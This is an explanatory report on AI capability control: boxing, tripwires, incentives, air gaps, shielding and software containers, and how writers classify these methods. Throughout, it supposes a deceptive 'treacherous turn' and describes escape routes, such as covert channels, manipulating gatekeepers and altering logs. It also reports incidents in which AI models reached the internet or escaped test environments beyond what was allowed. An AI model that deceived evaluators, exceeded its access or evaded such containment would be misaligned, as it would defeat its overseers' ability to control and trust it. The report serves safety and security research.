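# AI capability control: boxing, tripwires, limited channels and the case for layered safeguards

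## What capability control is and how its methods are classified

AI capability control means preventing harm by limiting what an AI system can do. Its methods include keeping the system off every network, restricting its answers to yes or no, running it on slow hardware and shutting it down automatically at a sign of danger. Writers on AI safety contrast capability control with motivation selection, which means preventing harm by shaping the system's goals. For example, a system might be able to reach the internet but have goals that give it no reason to.

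In this literature, saying that a machine "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it has a goal, meaning that its behaviour reliably steers towards some outcomes and away from others. A machine can have a goal in this sense whether or not it is conscious. Capability control is attractive because it seems to work without knowledge of the machine's goal, much as a builder can wall someone in without knowing what they are after.

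### The problem it answers

Operators may want to test or use a system whose goals they cannot verify. They would try most technologies first in the laboratory, then in a small field trial, then more widely, stopping if something went wrong. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this procedure fails for a system that can plan. A system with harmful goals and a good grasp of its situation would have reason to behave well during the trial and change course once it was strong enough to get away with it. Bostrom called this change a "treacherous turn". If such a turn is possible, safe and dangerous systems would both behave well under test, so the test tells operators little.

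The worry is greatest for a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans at almost every cognitive task, because it may outthink the operators trying to restrain it.

Bostrom described the difficulty as what economists call a principal-agent problem. John Danaher, a legal philosopher who summarised the book in posts for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the example of a buyer who hires an agent to find a house. The buyer cannot see how many houses the agent visited or how hard the agent bargained, and the agent mostly wants the fee. Companies have the same problem with their managers and have remedies for it, such as paying them partly in shares. An AI project has this problem between its sponsors and its engineers, and a new one between the engineers and the system they build. Bostrom called theLatter the control problem and thought it required new techniques.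 He insisted that the solution be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the system might be able to prevent anyone from adding it.

Some readers of Bostrom's book doubted that the problem was so hard. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group, collects two such reactions. The science writer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom gave too little attention to simply cutting the power, at the power station if necessary. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, saw unwanted behaviour as an engineering problem. He expected people who disliked an AI's decisions to change its algorithms, as they have corrected other machines. Both replies assume that people will notice the trouble in time and can still act, which much of capability control is meant to ensure.

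A rough model of an AI system, which Danaher also uses, helps to classify the methods. The system has a sensor that takes in information, a processor that transforms it, and an actuator through which the system acts, whether by moving a robotic arm or printing a line of text. Boxing, also called containment or confinement, means running a system where it can affect the outside only through channels its operators allow. It works mainly on the sensor and the actuator. A channel is any path by which information or influence passes into or out of the box, and a covert channel is one that carries information although nobody designed it to.

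Stunting means deliberately limiting a system's abilities by restricting its internal processing or its inputs, for example by withholding computing power or training data. A tripwire is a check that stops the system when it detects a sign of danger. Incentive methods change the system's circumstances, not the system itself, so that compliance serves its own goals. In discussions of boxing, an oracle is an AI system that acts only by answering questions, and a gatekeeper is a person who reads a boxed system's output or can grant it more access.

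### From leaking programs to confined AI

The idea of a box for software is older than the worry about superintelligence. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson published a short paper on what he called the confinement problem, which is how to let a program written by someone else work with a customer's confidential data without passing the data on. Lampson pointed out that blocking the obvious outputs is not enough, because a program can also leak data through paths that no designer meant for communication. He coined the term "covert channel" for these paths.

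In Lampson's problem, the program had no plans of its own. A malicious programmer would have had to write the leak in beforehand, and the danger was that secrets would get out. Writers on AI kept the structure of the problem but changed both assumptions. An AI program might devise the strategy itself, and it might influence people or machines outside its confinement as well as leak data.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, considered confinement in his 1993 essay on the technological singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, and dismissed it as impractical against a much faster mind. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed it at greater length in 2010. He considered creating advanced AI inside a simulated world, with strict control over what passed between that world and ours. He called the ideal case a "leakproof" singularity, but conceded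 that a perfectly leakproof one would be useless to the people outside. Chalmers also divided the possible constraints on an AI into internal ones, which concern the system's own make-up, and external ones, which concern its relations with us. His scheme groups limits on a system's abilities with the choice of its values, since both are internal, whereas most later authors separate the two.

In his 2012 paper *Leakproofing the Singularity*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy combined Lampson's vocabulary with Chalmers's question. He defined the AI confinement problem as keeping an AI in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from whoever is in charge of the confinement. Under this definition, any unauthorised exchange counts as an escape.

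Yampolskiy's definition covers information going into the system as well as coming out, while Lampson's problem covered only information coming out. The definition does not cover harm caused by information sent through an approved channel. If an oracle gives the gatekeeper an answer through that channel and acting on it proves disastrous, nothing has escaped under this definition, because every exchange was authorised. Confinement in this sense concerns only the channels, so preventing such harm also requires a limit on what the approved channel may carry or some assurance about the system's aims.

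### Four ways of sorting the methods

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave an early systematic classification in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), a paper about oracles. They separated capability control from motivational control and from checks and balances, in which several systems, or several parts of one system, monitor each other. They divided capability control into physical limits on what the oracle can do to the world and epistemic limits on what it can know about the world.

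Two years later Bostrom's book listed four kinds of capability control: boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires. Most later writers start from this list. Physical boxing keeps the machine from touching or signalling to its surroundings, while informational boxing restricts the messages that leave. *Capability control method*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, repeats the four and classes "anthropic capture" as an incentive method. This is the idea that an AI which suspects it is in a computer simulation may behave in whatever way it expects the simulators to reward.

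Bostrom sorted by mechanism. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, sorted by the stage at which a measure comes into play. Alexey Turchin set out to gather every known idea about boxing, arrived at more than 50 measures, and arranged them on the model of a nuclear power plant:

1. The design itself should be fail-safe, as a reactor has passive safety built in.
2. Operators should limit the system's capabilities, prevent it from improving itself without bound, and install circuit breakers that react to a treacherous turn. The counterpart in the plant is active monitoring of the chain reaction.
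3. Isolation should separate the system from the outside world, like the barriers around a reactor.
4. If everything else fails, people outside need some means of stopping an AI at large, as a plant has measures for mitigation at a distance.

The analogy determines the priority of the defences as well as their order. Engineers hold a power plant's chain reaction at a steady level so that an unlimited one, which the plant is not built to control, never starts. Turchin concluded that preventing unlimited self-improvement is the main instrument of AI boxing, and that isolation is a weaker defence in case that fails. Bostrom lists his four methods without ordering or prioritising them.

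Turchin also proposes rationing use, a measure that doesn't clearly fit into Bostrom's list. If each question to an oracle carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error, a thousand questions would leave about a 90 per cent chance of no such error. Rationing reduces the number of occasions on which things can go wrong, without making the system weaker or more isolated. The calculation treats each question as a separate draw with the same odds, which suits random faults much better than a system waiting for a good opportunity to cause harm.

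The most recent of the four schemes comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025) replaced "capability control" with "option control" as the name of the whole family. In his account, an AI's options depend on its capabilities and its environment. A brilliant hacker with no computer has few options for hacking, as does a dull one with an open network. Operators can therefore restrict dangerous options by limiting the AI's capabilities or its environment.

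Carlsmith divides the environment in two ways. The first division is between the local environment, where developers mean the AI to operate, such as a laboratory with good internal security, and the broader environment, which is the rest of the world, including how well countries would coordinate if an AI got loose. The second is between oversight and everything else. Someone who reviews an AI's outputs provides oversight, much as a prison guard watches and responds, while a missing network connection is a passive barrier like the prison's bars.

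The table compares the four schemes. Where an author has no class for a method, the cell gives the closest match or marks the method as unclassified.

| Method | What it limits | Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom | Bostrom | Turchin | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical isolation | Contact with the surroundings | Physical capability control | Boxing (physical) | Level 3, isolation | Environment, local |
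| Restricted output | Messages that leave the box | Capability control | Boxing (informational) | Level 3, isolation | Environment, local |
| Restricted knowledge | What the system can learn | Epistemic capability control | Stunting | Levels 2 and 3 | Mostly capability control |
| Reduced ability | How well the system can think and plan | No separate class | Stunting | Level 2, limits on capability | Capability control |
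| Tripwires | How far dangerous activity can go | No separate class | Tripwires | Level 2, circuit breakers | Environment, oversight |
| Other AI systems as checks | Errors or deception that pass unnoticed | Checks and balances | Treated under oracles | Level 2, AI to control AI | Environment, oversight |
| Incentives | The appeal of harmful action | No separate class | Incentive methods | No separate level | Other incentive shaping |
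| Measures after an escape | The damage an AI at large can do | No separate class | Outside the four methods | Level 4, remote measures | Environment, broader |
| Choice of goals | What the system wants | Motivational control | Motivation selection | Level 1, in part | Motivation control |

The table uses "capability control" in two senses. Bostrom uses it for the whole family of methods, including boxing, while Carlsmith uses it only for methods that limit what the AI itself is able to do. From here on, this report uses the term in Bostrom's sense and uses "stunting" for most of what Carlsmith means by it.

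Bostrom and Danaher classify limits on an AI's knowledge differently. Bostrom treats informational containment as a limit on what leaves the box, and puts limits on what enters under stunting. Danaher describes informational containment as covering both directions, then remarks that limiting the data an AI can process seems to overlap with it. The two do overlap, because withholding data from an AI closes a channel and also leaves the AI less informed. The label matters little as long as nobody counts the one restriction as two safeguards.

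Turchin's first level, fail-safe design, includes installing safe goals and values, which is motivation selection rather than capability control. His scheme orders measures by stage, so it does not need to separate the two. A scheme that classifies measures by what they limit must separate them, and incentives are the hardest measures to place.

A 2017 paper by Yampolskiy and two co-authors, which Turchin quotes, divides containment into seven engineering subproblems: threat modelling, the trade-off between security and usability, concrete mechanisms, the management of sensitive information, human factors, tripwires, and graceful degradation, which means losing protection gradually when parts of the system fail. Only concrete mechanisms and tripwires resemble methods in Bostrom's sense. A team has to address the other five whichever methods it picks.

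### Whether an incentive limits anything

Danaher found Bostrom's second category, incentive methods, confusing because it seemed to him to overlap with motivation selection. He explained the idea by comparing it to bringing up a child, whom parents socialise and train in an environment that encourages acceptable behaviour.

The comparison conflates two things that Bostrom separates. A child may refrain from stealing because it expects punishment or because it has come to care about other people's property, and Bostrom counts only the first as an incentive. He says that a process by which an AI acquired new, friendlier goals from living among humans would be a way of shaping what it wants. Danaher's other example, in which the designers first give an AI a desire for special reward tokens and then award them for good behaviour, does support his complaint. But Bostrom himself presents this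 scheme as a combination of an incentive with motivation selection, so the overlap is deliberate.

A commenter in the *Superintelligence 13* reading group made a clearer distinction. One can change an agent's goal, change how it decides what to do, or leave the agent unchanged and change the world so that different actions achieve the same goal. Incentives belong to the third category. Carlsmith's definition of option control is much the same, since it holds the AI's motivations fixed and changes only the options available to it.

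So an incentive is not motivation selection. Is it a limit on what the system can do? Carlsmith's account of the choice an AI faces helps here. The AI goes rogue, in his terms, when its best rogue option looks better by its own lights than its best non-rogue option. A simple expected-value version runs as follows. Let *p* be the AI's estimate of the chance that a harmful plan succeeds, *S* the value it places on success, *F* the value it places on failure, and *C* the value it places on cooperating. The AI attempts the plan when

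*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *C*.

Boxing and stunting are meant to change *p*. A reward for good conduct raises *C*, and a penalty lowers *F*. Motivation selection changes how the AI values the same outcomes.

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. Suppose an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and cooperation at 20. It will attempt the plan if it thinks the chance of success is above 20 per cent. A reward that raises the value of cooperation to 60 raises this threshold to 60 per cent, so an AI that believes it has an even chance will now cooperate. If the AI instead valued success at 10,000, its threshold with the same reward would be 0.6 per cent, and it would still attempt the plan at even odds. A barrier that really reduced the chance of success to zero would stop either AI from succeeding.

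Incentives therefore lack the feature that made capability control attractive, which is that it does not depend on what the system wants. Bostrom acknowledges that it would be hard to calibrate a reward without knowing something specific about the AI's motivations. Carlsmith is more hopeful and suggests offering rewards that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources or computing power. But he too expects serious difficulty in choosing the right size of reward for AIs with long-term goals that no finite amount of resources would satisfy.

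Incentives also differ from walls in that they work entirely through what the AI believes. A reward that the AI does not expect to receive cannot influence its choice, whereas a wall works regardless of the AI's beliefs.

On balance, Carlsmith's arrangement is better. He puts incentives in the same family as boxes because neither changes the AI's goals, but gives them a separate branch because an incentive leaves the harmful act available. Bostrom's single list obscures that difference. His grouping is defensible, though, because a barrier usually also acts as an incentive. Carlsmith notes that making it harder for a superintelligence to go rogue can affect its incentives even when some path remains open. For example, a box that fails in one of every ten escape attempts is poor containment but may still be a good deterrent for an AI with something to lose.

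### Whether a tripwire prevents harm or detects it

One might ask why tripwires are listed among methods for limiting what a system can do, since they seem to detect problems without stopping them, as a smoke alarm detects a fire without putting it out.

Bostrom's definition of a tripwire combines a diagnostic test with a shutdown, so a tripwire does more than detect. He places tripwires closer to stunting than to incentives because they don't depend on the system knowing the consequences of forbidden activity, or even knowing about the test. Turchin's nuclear comparison also combines detection with response. Detectors in a reactor register a rise in neutrons, and the emergency rods drop before the reaction damages the equipment that controls it.

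But the answer holds only when the response is fast enough and people respect it. Carlsmith lists the delay between a bad action and the reaction to it among the main difficulties for every kind of oversight. Bostrom adds that if impatient managers just switch the system back on, they have gained no safety, even if the mechanism worked well. Both problems concern the response, so they can occur however good the sensor is.

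How much a tripwire prevents also depends on what it monitors, and Danaher's summary separates three types. Ability tripwires test the system's skills regularly and halt development when a skill grows too fast or comes near a dangerous level. They act before the system can do the harm, and their effect is hard to distinguish from that of stunting. Behavioural tripwires react to an attempt to breach the containment, so they prevent a breach only if the shutdown finishes before the attempt succeeds. Content tripwires monitor the system's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as in how it represents its final values. They would act later than ability tripwires but earlier than behavioural ones, provided that people can read the internal states at all.

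Carlsmith's distinction between guards and bars correctly classifies a tripwire as a guard. A tripwire limits the system by responding to it, and it can fail in ways that a bar does not, because the response comes too late, nobody is paying attention, or a supervisor overrules it. A tripwire that the system knows about may also deter it, and to that extent is an incentive as well.

### A supplement to motivation selection

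Bostrom concluded that capability control can support motivation selection but cannot replace it. *Superintelligence 20*, from the same reading group, summarises his position that capability control is a short-term measure and that developers will at some point want to select their AIs' motivations. He considered physical confinement a worthwhile extra precaution that should never be the main one. He recommended stunting and tripwires as supplementary measures, mainly while a system is under development. Incentives that rely on laws and social pressure require a balance of power, which a sufficiently dominant AI would upset.

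There are two separate reasons for the verdict. First, limits devised by people may not hold a system that is much better than people at finding gaps, and nobody can check this in advance for a system that does not yet exist. Second, even a perfect box would make a system less useful, and a developer who accepts that loss does nothing to stop another developer from building an unrestricted system. *Superintelligence 13* concludes that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without providing a way to use it to its full capacity, much as slowing down AI research would. Turchin likewise calls boxing a local solution, since some researchers may not use it, out of neglect or malice.

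The reading-group notes then give a reason to doubt their own conclusion. A controlled AI might be almost as useful as one that shared its operators' goals, if the operators dealt with it in the right way, or it might at least help them reach a more stable situation. If so, stalling is worthwhile because it gives people time to do the work on motivations that everyone agrees is necessary.

*Superintelligence 14*, the reading group's next set of notes, describes Bostrom as looking for the best set of control methods for a given situation rather than the single best method. A weak method may be worth including if it is easy to implement and compatible with the others, while a strong one may be a bad choice if it rules the others out. Boxing combines well with what Bostrom called domesticity, a form of motivation selection that gives an AI goals of narrow scope. The box is meant to prevent the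 system from leaving, and the goals are meant to make it unwilling to leave if it could.

Later authors have accepted the verdict for superintelligence but expect more from capability control of less capable systems. Turchin thinks that many independent measures could give a relatively high probability of containing a human-level AI but may not be enough for a superintelligence, so he would use them to keep one from arising. Carlsmith observes that the definition of superintelligence limits stunting, because a system that developers have made worse than humans at some cognitive task is no longer a superintelligence in the full sense. He argues that a mature science of motivation control will probably be necessary by the time anyone builds a superintelligence.

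Carlsmith still counts restrictions on weaker systems among humanity's most promising paths. He means AIs that cannot overpower humanity given the countermeasures in place, but are capable enough to help greatly with the remaining safety problems. This gives capability control a larger role than that of a "supplement", but the approach depends heavily on whether such a range of ability exists and whether developers can tell when a system has left it. Bostrom raised a similar doubt about stunting in 2014, arguing that a system may find a way to make itself more intelligent if it is stunted too little, and is just another piece of software if it is stunted too much.

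## Air gaps, Faraday cages and other physical isolation

Physical isolation is the most literal form of boxing. Operators cut the machine's wired connections to the outside, give it no means of moving objects and, in stricter versions, block radio signals from passing through the walls. Most of these measures come from military and intelligence work, where engineers have long used them to keep secrets from leaking. Each measure closes one channel and does little about the others.

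### No network connection and no manipulators

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside. It closes the widest channel a modern AI system has, since a program with network access can send messages, copy files and operate other computers. Apart from stray signals, data can enter or leave an air-gapped computer only on a device that someone carries or through a person who reads the screen.

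A machine is not air-gapped in this sense if only software blocks its traffic, and a configuration error can leave it connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs and reports three incidents in which the company's Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, and both Anthropic and its testing partner believed this, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

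Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests that run without internet access by default, with testers verifying the isolation before each evaluation. The test environment keeps one outside connection, to the service that runs the model. This is a sensible repair, but the isolation still depends on settings, which can be misconfigured. A physical air gap avoids that risk, although someone can still plug in a cable.

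A system that controls no robotic arms, laboratory equipment or other machinery cannot directly build a device or alter its own housing. This restriction achieves little without an air gap, because a system with network access can ask or pay people to do physical work. It also rules out some valuable uses, and commercial developers are moving towards giving AI systems control of physical equipment. Anthropic, for example, has opened a research preview of a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices, starting with research laboratories and manufacturers.

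### How a shielded room works

Researchers have found that computers disconnected from networks still give off unintended emissions that can carry information. A Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that weakens electromagnetic fields crossing it, makes it harder to send information by radio in either direction.

Metal contains electrons that can move freely. An outside electric field pushes these electrons towards one side of the enclosure, leaving the other side positively charged. The separated charges produce their own field, which opposes the outside field within the enclosure, and the electrons keep shifting until the two fields cancel there. The cancellation is complete when the enclosure is a closed metal box and the outside field is steady.

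A radio wave's electric field reverses direction many times a second, so the charges never settle. They flow back and forth as currents in the wall, which reflect part of the wave and turn part of it into heat. The same happens to waves that start inside, which matter most for containment. A steady charge inside a cage that isn't earthed still produces a field outside, so engineers connect the metal to earth.

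Engineers measure shielding effectiveness in decibels (dB):

shielding effectiveness = 20 · log₁₀(field without shield / field with shield)

Each 20 dB of shielding effectiveness makes the field outside ten times weaker, so a shield that makes it a thousand times weaker provides 60 dB. A wave's power is proportional to the square of its field, so 60 dB cuts the power to a millionth. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives about 100 dB at frequencies from 100 MHz to 10 GHz for some existing enclosures designed to meet NSA 94-106, a US National Security Agency specification. At 100 dB, one ten-billionth of the power gets through.

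One ten-billionth is still not zero. The post therefore treats leakage as a quantity to limit, using a standard result called the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the maximum number of bits per second the channel can carry, B is the width of its frequency band, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. Shielding lowers S and therefore C. At 5 kilobits per second, copying out an AI model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, but sending a page of text would take about five seconds. A shield that prevents the theft of a model may therefore be much too weak to block a message.

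How thick the metal has to be depends on the frequency. A field that enters a conductor dies away exponentially, and the skin depth δ is the distance over which it falls to about 37 per cent of its strength at the surface:

δ = √(ρ / (π · f · μ))

In this formula ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f the frequency and μ the magnetic permeability. For copper, δ is about 0.07 mm at 1 MHz and about 9 mm at 50 Hz, the frequency of mains electricity in much of the world. A copper sheet 1 mm thick is therefore roughly 15 skin depths thick at 1 MHz, and almost nothing passes through it. At 50 Hz the same sheet is about a ninth of a skin depth thick, and absorption removes only about a tenth of the field.

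This is why thin shields do little against slow magnetic fields. Currents that circulate around a whole room add some protection, but they fade as the frequency falls, and a compass works normally inside a copper room. To block slow magnetic fields, engineers use thick steel or special magnetic alloys. The gap is less serious for containment because a slow field has only a narrow bandwidth B and so carries few bits.

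High-frequency fields hardly penetrate the metal, but they can leak through openings unless the openings are much smaller than the wavelength, which is 3 cm at 10 GHz. How well a room is shielded at high frequencies therefore depends heavily on its doors, vents and cable entries.

### Filtered power, bunkers and the off switch

A power cable that carries electricity into a shielded room can also carry a signal out, so the room needs a filter that passes current at the mains frequency and blocks faster variations. The filter narrows this channel but doesn't close it. According to *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a practical filter has to pass frequencies up to at least ten times that of the mains, or it wastes a significant amount of power.

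A bunker's thick, windowless walls muffle noise and block any line of sight, and its single guarded entrance lets the operators check who and what goes in and out. A bunker also keeps intruders out, which the other measures mostly do not. Someone who wants to steal or release an AI system may be a bigger danger than the system itself, at least while the system is weaker than the people around it.

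Cutting the power closes every channel at once, because a computer without electricity can't send anything. Unlike the other measures, it offers no protection until somebody uses it. Brian Clegg objected to Bostrom that people could simply switch a dangerous AI off at the power station. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether US authorities could stop an escaped system that way. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do it swiftly within the law.

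Colgan and colleagues place disconnecting a data centre from the grid last of six possible responses, after steps such as a shutdown by the developer or the data centre's operator. It is the most costly and least precise of the six. It may also fail, since on-site backup power kept data centres running when two recent events cut them off from the grid. Disconnection is also unlikely to help if a system can start running again on other computers faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

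An AI system in a purpose-built box is easier to shut down than one already at large in commercial data centres. Its operators know where the machine is, and they can install a breaker that cuts the mains and the backup supply together. Both advantages depend on the air gap, because the breaker stops only the copy running on that machine.

### Why the precautions should be "dumb"

In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed that physical precautions should be "dumb". A dumb precaution, such as concrete, is inert and makes no decisions, so a system gains no advantage against it by being clever. A guard who weighs reasons, however, can accept a bad one, and a program that decides which messages are harmless can make mistakes that a more intelligent system may be good at finding.

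The principle supports Carlsmith's separation of a prison's bars from its guards, and it explains why physical isolation appeals to people who are otherwise pessimistic about outwitting a superintelligence. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, likewise include Faraday shielding among safeguards that rely on physical limits, which constrain a superintelligence too. Dumb precautions are also easier to check. An inspector can confirm that a room has no network socket by walking around it, but can't rule out flaws in a large piece of security software by reading it.

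But the principle has limits, because an inert barrier blocks useful messages along with harmful ones. To get answers from the system, operators need a channel through the barrier and a rule for opening it, which a person or a program has to apply. The off switch has the same weakness. Even if it is a simple circuit breaker, people must decide when to throw it, and they may lack the facts or disagree about them. The principle is best read as advice to make as much of the box as possible out of inert parts, so that its safety depends on only a few judgements.

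### Where isolation is standard practice

Shielded rooms are common in some fields. Hospitals build MRI rooms as Faraday cages to keep outside radio signals from spoiling the images, and electronics firms test equipment in similar rooms.

The US government has the most developed rules for secrecy. Intelligence Community Directive 705, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, governs the rooms where agencies handle their most sensitive material. Its technical specifications cover construction, alarms, soundproofing and protection against emissions. Protection against emissions is codenamed TEMPEST, and NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92 gives the detailed requirements. CNSSI 7003 covers cables between protected areas, which run through hardened conduit with alarms.

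Few civilian computing centres work this way. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) noted that technologies to protect against emissions that reveal information existed but were mainly military. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks.) AI companies seem little better protected today. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its emissions, and its proprietary designs make this hard for independent researchers to study. Official guidance is at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, is an initial public draft that analyses security gaps and makes some basic recommendations.

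### Plans for frontier AI

The most detailed plan for moving the military measures into AI development comes from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the leading laboratories. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted requirements for "Security Level 5", a level of protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state attackers. They borrow from the official standards almost item by item:

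- The network for developing, training and internally using the most sensitive models has no external connections.
- Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. The authors ban windows except where safety codes require them, and those must stay shut and have shielding.
- Radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning protect the rooms, and every device uses a wire because the authors allow no wireless equipment.
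- Computers that hold the models sit in shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, inside inner enclosures with a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth. Larger transfers travel on encrypted physical media.
- Visitors pass through interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

The air gap here surrounds a whole network, which may include several data centres and offices joined by encrypted links. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether anyone can secure such long-distance links against attack by a state. If nobody can, the rule about physical media could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

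The plan is mainly a defence against thieves and spies. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned AI, meaning one with harmful goals, as a kind of insider threat. They expect defences against the two kinds of threat to overlap substantially, but leave measures specific to misaligned AI for later versions. The overlap is real for the outer wall but weaker inside, where an AI that runs research experiments has legitimate access that a burglar lacks. The plan keeps such experiments outside the inner enclosures and confines them separately.

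Laboratories have so far isolated their models only partially. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, security experts said that air-gapped testing might now be essential (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). In October the company announced that its frontier models would have no internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It did not adopt a full air gap, which it said "isn't currently feasible" because the infrastructure needs some external connections. *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents to Use* (Pearl, 2026) describes the substitute, a simulated internet in which the company's agents can operate.

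OpenAI's reason suggests that materials are not the main expense. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the parts for a set of enclosures, sensors and jamming equipment would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the computers they surround. That estimate is based on three weeks of research and excludes the guards and inspections the scheme relies on. The design is also meant for an easier task than containing an AI. It would help inspectors verify that a data centre's owner was following an international agreement, and it tolerates leaks of a few kilobits per second.

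The larger drawback is slower work. Babcock and colleagues expected an air gap to burden developers significantly. Under the Security Level 5 draft, programmers inside the inner enclosures may not write and run code interactively, and every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs. Thiergart and colleagues began with construction and hardware because companies cannot add these at short notice. They want laboratories to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

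### What isolation leaves open

No amount of shielding affects the answers that people read, so a harmful answer can still leave through the approved channel.

People can also get data past physical isolation by carrying it on storage media. According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to RAND's proposals, the Stuxnet computer worm already defeated air gapping, and human manipulation could easily defeat a Faraday cage. An AI project can hardly ban carried media, since training takes large amounts of outside data. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all such data in a physically separate area until it has passed automated screening, with people reviewing what the screening flags. They admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

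Strict isolation can also lead people to break it. Babcock and colleagues warned that developers may create unintended connections to get around technical problems. The more an air gap slows people down, the more often they will be tempted to bypass it. A somewhat looser rule that everyone follows may therefore protect better than a stricter one that tired engineers work around.

Even an unbreached air gap gives only partial protection. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) argues that disconnection does not protect the tests themselves, the systems that monitor them or the hardware, which an AI might modify in ways that last beyond the test.

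Operators usually box a system to learn whether they can safely let it out. Suppose a team tests a system in a sealed room, reads logs that show good behaviour, and then connects it to a network. If the system could have altered the logs, the team can't trust them, and the air gap has only delayed any harm. If the system could have left something behind in the machine, the next test on that machine is unreliable too. Preventing this requires barriers inside the computer, between the system and the software that records its behaviour.

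## Software containers

A software container is a layer of software between an AI system and the computer it runs on, and it limits what the system can read, change and contact. In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues said containers should let researchers test a system they don't fully understand without letting it do harm, and trust the results. An air gap only partly prevents harm during testing and does almost nothing to make the results trustworthy.

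An AI system can need a container even if it isn't hostile. The paper considers a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to get the highest possible score in a video game. It would treat a fault in the game like any other feature and use it if that raised the score. Some faults give access to the computer running the game, so a capable enough system could end up acting on a real machine without having any goal beyond the game.

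### Six requirements

Babcock and colleagues start from an ideal in which the system runs as a series of pure, deterministic function calls. Each step then depends only on its stated inputs, always gives the same output for them and changes nothing else. Their six requirements rule out departures from that ideal:

1. The container should prevent unintended channels, for input as well as output. A disk that still holds deleted files from an earlier project is an unintended input, because the system might read them.
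2. It should keep logs and debugging information trustworthy. When a programmer pauses the system and inspects its memory, the screen should show the computation that actually took place, not a version the system prepared for the programmer.
3. It should make automatic checks reliable. If a check halts the system whenever it opens a file outside its own folder, the system must not be able to remove that check or study it in detail.
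4. It should make runs reproducible. If the system behaves oddly on Monday, the team should be able to attach more instruments on Tuesday, repeat the run on the same inputs and see the same behaviour. All randomness must therefore come from a recorded starting number, never from accidents such as which of two processes finishes first.
5. It should allow a secure reset. Erasing the disk after a test is not enough if the system could also alter the firmware, the built-in software that starts up a device.
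6. It should isolate tests from each other. If researchers put the same questions to two copies of a system on one machine in order to compare the answers, neither copy should be able to send the other a message.

Only the first of the six requirements concerns contact with the outside, and it covers more than the network connection. No software available in 2016 met all six. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy thought that a team could meet them by combining existing techniques with a few new components.

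### Four barriers

The existing techniques come from ordinary computer security and follow its principle of least privilege, which is to give each program only the access it needs. They nest inside one another, and each depends on something the developers have to trust.

The innermost barrier is the programming language. A memory-safe language such as Rust or Haskell confines a program to the memory that holds its own data, whereas common mistakes in C++ can corrupt memory in ways an attacker can exploit. In principle, a memory-safe program that contains no network instructions cannot open a connection, however clever the AI it implements. But the developers still have to trust the hardware and every library the program calls. In AI work, the libraries are the weak point because programmers wrote many of them in C++ for speed, with little thought for security.

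An operating-system sandbox works one level further out. Programs must go through the kernel, the part of the operating system with full control of the hardware, to open a file or send data. Sandboxes such as seccomp on Linux switch off most kinds of request to the kernel before any risky code runs. They work with any programming language, but they fail if the kernel has an exploitable flaw. Mainstream systems contain tens of millions of lines of code, which by the usual rule of thumb implies thousands of faults. Gernot Heiser, who works on secure operating systems, cites about ten critical exploits a year for Linux in *seL4* (2026).

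A virtual machine uses features of the processor to run a complete operating system inside another one. The inner system has its own kernel and files, and it can access only the hardware that a managing program, the hypervisor, presents to it. A flaw in the inner kernel is therefore not enough to let a program reach the real machine, but developers must still trust the hypervisor, the devices it simulates and the processor. A stricter variant, used by malware analysts, imitates every processor instruction in software, but this makes programs run much more slowly.

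The outermost barrier is an outbound filter, which controls what leaves over the network. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes a typical arrangement in which a proxy server outside the sandbox passes traffic only to approved domains. The limits apply to every program the agent starts. The developers have to trust the proxy, and trust that nothing a program can do at an approved address is harmful.

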